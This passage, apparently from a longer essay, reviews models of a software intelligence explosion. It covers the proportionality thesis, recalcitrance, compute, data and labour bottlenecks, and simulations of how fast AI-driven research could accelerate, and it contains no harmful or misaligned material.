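Chalmers, writing two years after the debate, explicitly stated the missing premise, the proportionality thesis. Let G be a system's design ability, and let G′ be the highest design ability of any system it could create. The thesis requires the elasticity of G′ with respect to G to be at least one, so if one system's G is 10 percent higher than another's, its G′ must be at least 10 percent higher too.

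Chalmers lists three "structural obstacles" to an explosion. Intelligence might have a ceiling close to the human level, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish from one generation to the next. Chalmers calls diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle", but he is more worried that people or machines will choose not to build the next system. He also argues that a limited gain in intelligence would have some of the same effects as an explosion if it came with a large gain in speed.

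The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers later replied that each new system in the argument is defined as exceeding the last by at least a fixed amount, so McDermott would have to dispute the premise that such systems will continue to appear. This is logically correct, but that premise rests on the proportionality thesis, which was the original point of dispute.

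The thesis also leaves out how long each improvement takes. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 2, so that r is 0.5. AI can still keep improving itself by 10 percent without limit, but each step takes 10 percent longer than the last. The thesis therefore implies an r of at least one only if every generation takes the same amount of time. Under that condition, the percentage gain per generation is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it does not shrink as long as β is no larger than λ. Even then, growth at exactly r = 1 is exponential, which is not explosive in the sense used here.

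The same formula shows how pessimistic Chalmers's example of diminishing returns is. With an r of 0.5, gains that start at 10 percent per generation fall to 9.1, 8.3 and then 7.7 percent, while in his example they fall to 5 and then 2.5 percent. If λ is 1, β would have to be about 8 to produce the first of his drops, which is higher than the figure for corn and soybeans, and about 15 to produce the second. His series levels off because the rate at which improvements get harder keeps rising, which goes well beyond the ordinary finding that ideas get harder to find.

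### Bostrom's recalcitrance

In the model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (design effort weighted by its quality) divided by recalcitrance. Jones's equation takes this form if optimisation power is R^λ and recalcitrance is proportional to A^(β−1).

Recalcitrance therefore rises only if β is above 1. When β is between 0 and 1, recalcitrance falls even though ideas are getting harder to find, as happened with computer chips.

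Falling recalcitrance is not always enough for an explosion. If AI does all the research and λ is 1, any steady power-law fall produces one. But if λ is 0.6, recalcitrance has to drop by more than 24 percent each time the technology level doubles, to make up for duplicated work.

Bostrom's explosive scenario, in which recalcitrance halves with every doubling of intelligence, sets β to zero, as Solomonoff's model does.

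### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned the premise into a research question. How much further improvement does a mind get when it invests its gains in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms? Yudkowsky calls this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and describes three possibilities:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", exponentially more work brings only linear gains. An AI that does 1,000 units of work gains about 6.91 units, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Reinvesting that gain raises it only to 6.915.
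- In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up growth gradually, and the world economy as a whole continues to contribute more than any single system. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- In an "intelligence explosion", an AI improves itself quickly by rewriting its software or getting hold of many more computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

Improvement fizzles out so soon because the AI does only one batch of work. If it kept working, the same logarithm would lead to Felten's T log T growth, which is slow but has no limit.

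**Human evolution.** Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is that the evolution from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky adds that the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and that it did not take a thousand times as many genes to build as a chimpanzee's. On this view, brains improved at a steady or rising pace under roughly constant selection pressure.

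If that is right, β is at most 1. But an explosion needs β to be below λ, and we have no measurement of λ from evolution. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, progress would accelerate under constant selection but slow down in an AI loop. Selection may also not have been constant. Yudkowsky suggests that it favoured better brains more strongly in the last few million years, which would make progress look easier than it was. Hanson attributes much of the human advantage over chimpanzees to culture, which lets people accumulate one another's discoveries without much improvement in brain design.

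The evidence also covers intelligence only up to the human level. Yudkowsky expects returns to stay high for some distance beyond that, because human thinking has many visible flaws and correcting them might speed up the mental part of science a thousandfold. Hanson replied that people may see a flaw in something, such as a car bumper that is too heavy, without knowing how to make the thing itself.

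Human chess players seem to gain rating points roughly in proportion to the time they spend studying, whereas programs need exponentially more computing to keep gaining points at a steady rate. Yudkowsky explains the difference by arguing that IBM's Deep Blue searched through raw sequences of moves, while Kasparov had learned the regularities of the game. Steeply diminishing returns would then be a weakness of crude algorithms, which a better AI could avoid. But the comparison mixes two kinds of input, because hours of study build up knowledge, while a larger search of the kind Deep Blue made has to be redone at each move.

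Yudkowsky guesses that an AI somewhere between the two might improve itself ten times faster with ten thousand times as much computing power. If computing power counts as research effort, λ is 0.25, so even in this favorable example an explosion requires a β below 0.25.

**Chips.** Yudkowsky argued that since Moore's law is exponential now, it would be odd if it stayed exponential once the improving computers did the research. One objection is that chip engineers already use computers, and progress has still been exponential. Yudkowsky guessed that taking away ten years of improvements in those computers would lengthen a doubling from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen, which would make the existing loop weak. Hanson cited a chip expert, Jed Harris, who seemed to disagree. If Harris is right, chip progress already involves a fairly strong loop that has neither flatlined nor exploded, whereas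 if Yudkowsky is right, we can infer little about a strong loop from past steady growth. The later estimate that r for chips is about 5 supports Yudkowsky's argument, though it comes from measuring how fast research effort grew, which his model left out.

Yudkowsky did not turn any of this into an estimate. The physicist Enrico Fermi could calculate that the first nuclear reactor would sustain a chain reaction somewhere between its 56th and 57th layers, because physicists understood neutrons and uranium. Nobody understood the range of possible thinking algorithms nearly as well. Yudkowsky therefore asked each side to write down its assumed curve of returns and check it against history, so that evidence can rule out some curves.

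In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that real progress would include too many jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls for mathematics to predict its course. He therefore chose to "stick to qualitative predictions", and predicted that AI would explode. But whether a loop explodes depends on whether r is 0.9 or 1.1, and no qualitative argument is precise enough to establish which.

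## Compute, human work and data as limits on the feedback

Knowing r exactly would not be enough to tell whether a loop explodes. The condition that r exceeds one assumes that research effort rises in proportion to software quality. Effort may rise much less if research has a bottleneck, meaning an input that software can't replace, such as chips for experiments, human judgement or fresh training data.

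Bottlenecks and harder-to-find ideas both slow progress, but in different ways. When ideas get harder to find, the same research effort produces less progress, whereas a bottleneck keeps research effort from growing as fast as the software improves. In Jones's equation, with constant λ and β, a loop that accelerates at the start keeps accelerating. But a bottleneck tightens as everything else becomes abundant, so a loop can start out explosive and later slow down.

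### How easily one input replaces another

Suppose a cook makes pancakes from flour and eggs. If the recipe requires a fixed ratio of the two, a hundred extra eggs without extra flour make no extra pancakes. If a recipe calls only for eggs, brown and white ones can replace each other completely. Most recipes fall somewhere in between. Extra eggs can replace some of the flour, but each one helps less than the last, and with too many the result is no longer a pancake.

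Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If flour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to eggs, cooks use σ percent less flour per egg. σ is zero for the rigid recipe and infinite for brown and white eggs.

In AI research, one input is labour, L, the thinking that people and AI systems do. The other is compute for experiments, K. A standard formula, here with equal weights on the two, is:

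speed of research = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and research speed approaches a cap of (½)^(1/ρ). The cap is about 5 when σ is 0.7, and 5.7 when ρ is −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71). The table shows how many times faster research becomes when only labour grows.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
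|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |

How quickly extra labour loses its effect matters more for a feedback loop than the cap does. In the second row, 1 percent more labour speeds up research by 0.5 percent at the start, by 0.28 percent once labour has grown tenfold, and by 0.14 percent once it has grown a hundredfold. If labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software, and β is 0.2, as it was for computer chips, progress accelerates as long as 1 percent more labour speeds up research by more than 0.2 percent. That lasts until the software is about 32 times better, when its percentage growth rate peaks at 1.6 times the starting rate. When the software is about 3,600 times better, the growth rate is back where it started and still falling.

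With σ at 0.83, the same loop would accelerate until the software was about a thousand times better. But if β is 0.5 or more, neither loop ever accelerates. A loop with an r of 1.5 would pass the usual test but slow down from the start, because half of its research input is compute that never grows.

### Where the sixfold cap comes from

The figure of 0.7 comes from a 2014 study of labour and capital in US manufacturing by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, cites the figure and concludes that if AI research is similar, a software intelligence explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. The essay acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself, but gives two other reasons to expect a bottleneck. First, among the software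 fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. Second, past automation of research has brought no dramatic acceleration, much as Jones observed.

The cap of about six comes from Tom Davidson's reconstruction of this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Under that cap, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only about six times as fast as it does now. Davidson finds any cap below ten implausible and doubts caps below thirty. Such researchers could design better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the code. A washing machine factory has few comparable ways to get more out of its equipment.

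Davidson also doubts that the factory estimates apply. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AI systems might make that adjustment in days or weeks. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not the effect of making workers smarter. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times.

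These are good reasons to distrust the factory figure, but they don't provide a measurement to replace it. Davidson's range for σ, roughly 0.83 to 1, depends on judgements about how fast research could go. Within that range, compute would hardly slow an explosion in its early stages but might well slow it after a few orders of magnitude. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent, where an explosion means that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

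Davidson also questions, in the Forethought post, whether compute is the right input to count. Researchers need compute to run experiments, but better software reduces how much they need for an experiment on a model of a given ability. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of these experiments, so thinking and experiments grow together and neither limits the other.

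A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that their number does not rise. Davidson replies that over the previous ten years the biggest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, so the world could run far fewer experiments of that size, yet progress did not slow. This is strong evidence against the view that research needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, because the number of researchers also grew, and the extra researchers could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

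### Evidence from AI companies' spending

If a company can easily replace one input with another, it should buy much more of whichever becomes relatively cheap. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses this idea to estimate σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data run from 2014 to 2024 but contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Each observation consists of estimates of the number of staff, their wages, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute used for research.

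Two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. With raw compute as the input, σ was 2.58, which means that thinking easily replaces compute. When the input was instead the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which thinking cannot replace compute at all.

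The same purchases can support both answers. For example, a hypothetical company's staff and wages stay the same while the price of computing halves. It buys eight times as much research compute, and its largest training run also becomes eight times as big. Measured per unit of computing, the implied elasticity is 3, because purchases rose eightfold when the price halved (2^3 = 8). But a full-size experiment now costs four times as much, since it uses eight times the computing at half the price. The company runs as many of these experiments as before with the same staff, so measured per experiment, the implied elasticity is zero.

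Neither version is clearly right. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, and it does. The other version has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a news report of how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, as in the invented example. They acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

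The choice between the two has large consequences. In the notation used here, Whitfill and Wu derive these conditions for explosive growth once AI can do all the thinking:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above one | r > 1 |
| Exactly one | r × labour's share of research input > 1 |
| Below one | β < 0, so ideas must get easier to find |

For example, if σ is exactly one and labour makes up a third of research input, r has to exceed 3. If σ is below one, the condition is so demanding that, if it were met, a fixed team of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The last row concerns only growth that accelerates indefinitely. It does not exclude a temporary acceleration, which could still be large, like the one that ended when software was 32 times better.

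### Improvements that need larger models

Compute may also limit software progress because some inventions help mainly in large models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions responsible.

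They first trained small models with and without individual changes. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer used in today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.9. They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, and the gap widened as performance improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

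When the results are extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, switching to an early Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Choosing a better balance between model size and the amount of training data reduces it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the reconstruction's total reduction of 3,360 times. Much of what looked like progress from a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from two of them, whose benefits grew as companies bought more compute.

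The technology level, A, measures how much compute better software saves, but its apparent growth can depend on which design is used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains ever larger models of a single modern design and invents nothing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63 percent a year compared with the LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

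In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so training runs could not keep growing as they did in the past. Using figures from an earlier version of the study, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7 if training runs had stayed fairly small. If research effort had grown just as fast, r would be about half as large as it seemed. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that a reduction this large could very plausibly block an explosion. Gundlach and colleagues add that a shortage of compute would make scale-dependent algorithms less useful, and also harder to find because they look unimpressive in small experiments.

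The extrapolation is the weak part of this evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the extrapolation extends the results of small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The paper also notes that AI systems improved greatly during a recent year in which training compute grew little, which seems hard to explain by scale alone. Even if past inventions depended on scale, that does not necessarily count against an explosion. An explosion would begin with far more compute than researchers had in the 2010s, and there might be many inventions that work at that scale that nobody has yet had the chance to find.

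### Efficiency and capability

Human work can also be a bottleneck if AI can do only some of the tasks that research requires. Jones's equation doesn't capture this problem when research effort is a single quantity, because enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the usual equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

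Tadepalli keeps Jones's equation for how research effort improves technology, but models that effort as a combination of many complementary tasks. People can do any task, while AI can do only a share α of them. The number of people and the stock of chips running the AI workers are fixed. Better technology raises both efficiency, the amount of work AI does per chip on tasks it can already do, and capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all. Getting better at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency, though most people would call it an improvement in ability. When technology improves by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks left to people, 1 − α, shrinks by μ percent.

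Efficiency fails alone because people hold up the rest of the work. Suppose AI can do half the tasks and never learns the others. Everyone moves to the half that AI can't do, and AI gets through its own half as fast as anyone likes. Research can still never exceed this multiple of what people could do by themselves:

cap = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The cap is then about 6 when AI can do half the tasks, 370 when it can do 90 percent, and 134,000 when it can do 99 percent. Automating more tasks raises the cap very quickly, but efficiency gains alone cannot get past it.

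Improving capability alone also doesn't produce an intelligence explosion, but for a different reason. If AI learns to do more tasks but each chip does no more work than before, the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks. Total research effort can't exceed the human workforce plus the AI workforce, and neither is growing. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows, as it does with any fixed number of researchers.

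An explosion therefore requires both of these inequalities to hold:

efficiency: λ × η > β

capability: λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

The left-hand sides show how much a 1 percent improvement in technology would speed up research through each route, apart from the factor 1 − σ. That factor appears because a 1 percent fall in the share of tasks left to people raises the cap by 1/(1 − σ) percent, or about 2.6 percent when σ is 0.61. Dividing each left-hand side by its right-hand side gives the efficiency returns and the capability returns. Both must exceed one, because the smaller of the two determines whether growth speeds up or slows down in the long run. If A measures efficiency, η is one and the efficiency returns equal r.

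In this model, AI never does all the research. An explosion only requires the share left to people to shrink fast enough, so Tadepalli can look for signs of one in current trends.

Tadepalli measures efficiency returns by comparing the growth rates of efficiency and staff, a method that also works for computer chips. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, a continuously compounded rate of 86 percent. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, a rate of 92 percent. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives returns of 1.07.

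The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree widely. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, this estimate is 117 percent a year. Two estimates from training language models and image classifiers are somewhat lower. The fourth is only 9 percent a year and comes from the part of Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction that doesn't depend on scale. Efficiency returns would be about 1.4 using only the highest estimate and about 0.1 using only the lowest.

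Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses task length, measured by how long a human expert takes. The model assumes an AI system can do every task shorter than its METR time horizon and none that are longer. The share of research it can automate is then the share of working hours people spend on tasks shorter than that horizon.

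The next step is to estimate how working hours are spread across short and long tasks. In METR's own collection, the share of hours in tasks longer than a given length is roughly proportional to that length to the power −1.31, at least above four hours. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, but Tadepalli attributes only 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to extra compute, which would stop growing in a software explosion. Software alone would then shrink the share of work left to people at a continuous rate of about 116 percent a year. This is 3.45 times the roughly 34 percent that the capability condition requires, calculated before rounding.

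This estimate depends on METR's tasks, and only 15 of those with measured times take longer than four hours. The longest takes 18.5 hours. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. If long, messy projects are more common in real research than in METR's collection, the share of work left to people shrinks more slowly than the calculation implies.

Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Efficiency returns exceeded one in 56 percent of the draws, capability returns in 85 percent, both in 49 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Efficiency was the tighter limit in four draws out of five. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

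The 49 percent is the share of draws that meet both conditions when the inputs come from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable ranges or weights would give a different share. The simulation also varies only the inputs, not the model itself, which omits compute for experiments. If full-size experiments were a fixed input that nothing could replace, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, none of the draws would produce a lasting explosion. But if AI became able to do every research task, the capability condition would no longer apply and the share would rise to 56 percent. The model also leaves out any special effect of AI having better research judgement than the best people.

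### Training data

Data may have contributed more to past software progress than algorithms did. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small language models using the public model designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer designs by a factor of 3.7. Most of the collections were different selections from the same web crawl, and selection cannot keep improving the text forever if the stock is fixed. Patel and Han did not test whether AI-written text can replace that stock. They note that careful selection may matter less for large models, which can learn from much more text of mixed quality.

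Work on data may also be hard to automate. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical newsletter post from 2025, describes it as a matter of intuition and luck. In one project, a small set of artificial examples meant to teach a model to follow instructions unexpectedly made it better at mathematics. But much of the progress that Patel and Han measured came from work that automated researchers could do by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. Data might therefore improve faster once AI does the research.

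Forethought argues in a 2026 post that a data shortage would slow an explosion without stopping it. Part of software progress is learning the same things from less data, so the feedback loop does not need an ever larger supply. Good data would become harder to produce once AI surpassed the human experts who now supply it. AI would also have to master the new techniques it invents without the millions of human-written explanations that exist for today's techniques. But if these problems made every doubling take 50 percent longer, successive doublings would take 18, 15.6 and 13.7 months instead of 12, 10.4 and 9.1, so progress would still accelerate.

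That reply depends on the delay being the same at every step. A constant delay changes only the constant c in Jones's equation, which doesn't affect whether growth is explosive. If each improvement in AI made the next improvement in data harder, the shortage would raise β, and a large enough increase would make growth slow down instead of accelerate. Patel and Han measured only small models trained mostly on human text, so their results can't show whether the delay would stay constant or grow beyond the human level.

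## Delays, ceilings and the size of an acceleration

Whether r exceeds one determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after AI takes over the research, but not how fast progress is at that moment or how far it can go. Progress can therefore be dramatic for a year even when r is below one, or accelerate almost unnoticed when r is above one.

### A large jump and a small acceleration

Suppose a company's software has been doubling in efficiency every 12 months. The company then adds 31 AI researchers for every human one, which raises its research effort 32-fold. If λ is 0.6, progress becomes 8 times as fast, because 32^0.6 = 8. From then on, better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers. But if β is 0.8, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before.

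In the first year after the jump, the software improves about 42-fold instead of twofold. Progress takes more than six years to slow to its old pace, and by then the software is about 33,000 times better. Some of this comes from the workforce's size alone, since the software would still improve about eightfold in the first year if the number of AI researchers never grew.

Now suppose another company hands its research to AI without any jump, so its next doubling still takes 12 months. Here λ is 0.6 and β starts at 0.4, so r starts at 1.5. This company's software can never become more than 64 times better. As it approaches that ceiling, improvements get harder to find, and r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero.

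| | r = 0.75, after an eightfold jump | r = 1.5 at first, with a ceiling at 64 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 1.6 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 1.8 months | 10.4 months |
| 3rd doubling | 2.1 months | 9.6 months |
| 4th doubling | 2.4 months | 9.6 months |
| 5th doubling | 2.8 months | 11.0 months |
| 6th doubling | 3.2 months | 16.7 months |
| Total for a 64-fold improvement | 14 months | 69 months |

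The second company would have needed 72 months at a steady 12 months per doubling. Its explosive feedback gets it there three months sooner, and then progress stops.

### A simulation with both a jump and a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden combine these effects in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their scenario begins when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's stock of chips stays the same, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

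The simulation has four uncertain inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r × labour's share of research input | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λ × labour's share of research input | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The second and fourth inputs include labour's share because experiments also need chips, whose number is fixed. In the median case, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25, so r is 2.4. Multiplying r by labour's share, which is one half, gives 1.2. The fourth input measures duplication. At its median, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by only 23 percent.

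The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from a calculation with the same values. With 30 times as many researchers, progress is 2.8 times as fast, since many duplicate one another's work. If each one also thinks 30 times as fast, progress speeds up by a further factor of 5.5, because faster thinking doesn't add to the duplication. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 15. Five AI researchers in a survey gave answers that implied a factor of 10 or 28, depending on how the interviewers asked. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

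How far software can improve before it reaches its limits is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 computing operations. They guess that training the first fully automated AI researchers will take between a hundred and a million times as many, so matching human efficiency would be a gain of 2 to 6 factors of ten. They expect another 4 to 10 beyond that, partly because people learn from far less data than their brains could probably use and spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each factor of ten counts as one year of progress. The largest historical gain in training efficiency they cite is only a factor of a hundred,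 over three years.

They then drew the inputs at random and ran the model many times:

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% of runs | 41% of runs |
| At least 10 years | 18% of runs | 12% of runs |

Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. A year of progress here includes the gains from adding chips, which the simulation doesn't allow. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so matching three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software progress.

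Much of the acceleration in these results comes from the initial jump. With every input at its median, the effective value of r falls from 1.2 to 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in doublings. Up to that point, feedback raises the pace by less than a third, on top of the eightfold jump. Feedback contributes more by preventing the quick slowdown that would occur with a fixed workforce.

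Davidson and Houlden stress that the percentages summarise guesses about the inputs, and a different guess about the ceiling would change the percentages. They also assume that r declines steadily, but returns might collapse long before software reaches the ceiling, or stay high until software is within a factor of ten of it.

### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

A more recent calculation leaves out both the jump and the ceiling. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, ask how long AI progress would take to become ten times as fast once AI does all the research. They average published estimates for three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4.

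The rest follows from the equation for the whole loop:

1. The growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39.
2. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long.
3. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings, because 1.31^8.5 is roughly 10.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about the recent pace. Nine doublings, each 76 percent as long as the last, take about 17 months.

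A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

This result requires r to stay at 1.4 while software improves several hundredfold, research effort to rise in proportion to software quality, and neither compute nor data to become a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues state these conditions and regard the evidence on compute as mixed. Their calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace. They estimate elsewhere in the paper that a single company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, and a workforce that large would probably make the pace jump at the start.

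λ matters as much as r here, and its value of 1.40 is unusually high. If λ were 0.6 and r were unchanged, β would be 0.43. Each doubling would then take 89 percent as long as the last, and reaching a tenfold pace would take about three years instead of a year and a half. Software would also have to become almost a million times better, instead of about 360 times, so progress would be much more likely to hit a ceiling first.

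### The time needed to retrain models

By the end of Chan and colleagues' calculation, software doubles every two weeks. But companies currently take three months or more to train a leading model from scratch. If better algorithms help only after companies have used them to train a new model, they can't speed up research every two weeks.

Davidson examines this delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose λ − β is 0.2, so that the pace of software research doubles after every five doublings of software. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company also has to halve its training time. It can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The pace then doubles after every six doublings instead of five.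 Progress still accelerates, but each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the one before, instead of 13 percent less.

The delay from retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If the pace of progress would otherwise have doubled with every doubling of software, retraining means the pace doubles only once every two doublings of software.

Retraining also matters more if automation arrives suddenly. Davidson's spreadsheet model starts with software already doubling every month, about ten times as fast as when he wrote. In one version, the software level becomes infinite after 5 months if new algorithms take effect immediately. This takes 10 months if training runs initially last 30 days, and 16 months if they initially last 100 days. From this and similar simulations, Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless companies have shortened their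 training runs beforehand or can greatly improve existing AI systems without retraining them.

When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, the results hardly changed, and 19 percent of simulation runs still had at least ten years of progress in one year. However, none of these models limits how short a training run can become. Halving the compute a training run needs halves its duration only if the work still divides well among the chips, and some steps may take a minimum time however good the software is.

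### Growth with a fixed generation time

Ord's August 2026 paper works out what would happen if each trip around the feedback loop took some minimum time. It calls the time for one trip the generation time. Jones's equation has no generation time, because every small gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one.

Suppose that each generation takes three months and adds A² to the technology level, which starts at 1:

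| Months | A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 42 |
| 12 | 1,806 |
| 15 | 3,263,442 |

A doubles in the first generation, triples in the second and grows sevenfold in the third. The multiplier grows without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But only eight generations fit into two years, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite after two years. The same is true at any other date, so there is no singularity, however much A grows in each generation.

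In the continuous version of this loop, A rises at a rate of A² per three months and becomes infinite after three months. By then, A has only doubled in the version with generations.

In a milder and more realistic case, with λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and a first doubling of 12 months, the software level in Jones's equation becomes infinite after about 7.7 years. If the loop starts at the same pace but gains take effect only once every three months, software at that date is roughly 9,000 times better than at the start, and it improves about 27-fold over the following year. Growth is still accelerating, but there is no abrupt change at the predicted date of the singularity.

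Ord next allows generations to get shorter, and proves that a loop made of separate generations reaches a singularity exactly when it meets two conditions:

- **The Zeno condition:** generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
- **The boundlessness condition:** the technology level eventually passes every finite value if the generations continue.

Suppose the first generation takes three months. If each later generation takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many generations take 30 months in total, so the loop meets the Zeno condition. If the generations instead take 3, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 months and so on, the total time grows without limit and the loop fails the condition.

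The boundlessness condition is much easier to meet. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough. But greatly exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each generation multiplies A by 2^A, which is much faster growth than in the table, but generation times shrink only in proportion to 1/n, so no singularity occurs. Whether there is a singularity therefore depends mainly on how quickly generation times shrink, and hardly at all on how much each generation achieves.

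Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, but that software is only a small part of what makes AI good at research. If the other parts stayed the same, rewriting it would probably soon stop producing improvements.

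This suggests that an explosion would happen in phases. Progress starts out exponential at human speed and accelerates while AI shortens the generations. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as AI approaches a ceiling. A curve fitted to the accelerating phase would predict a singularity.

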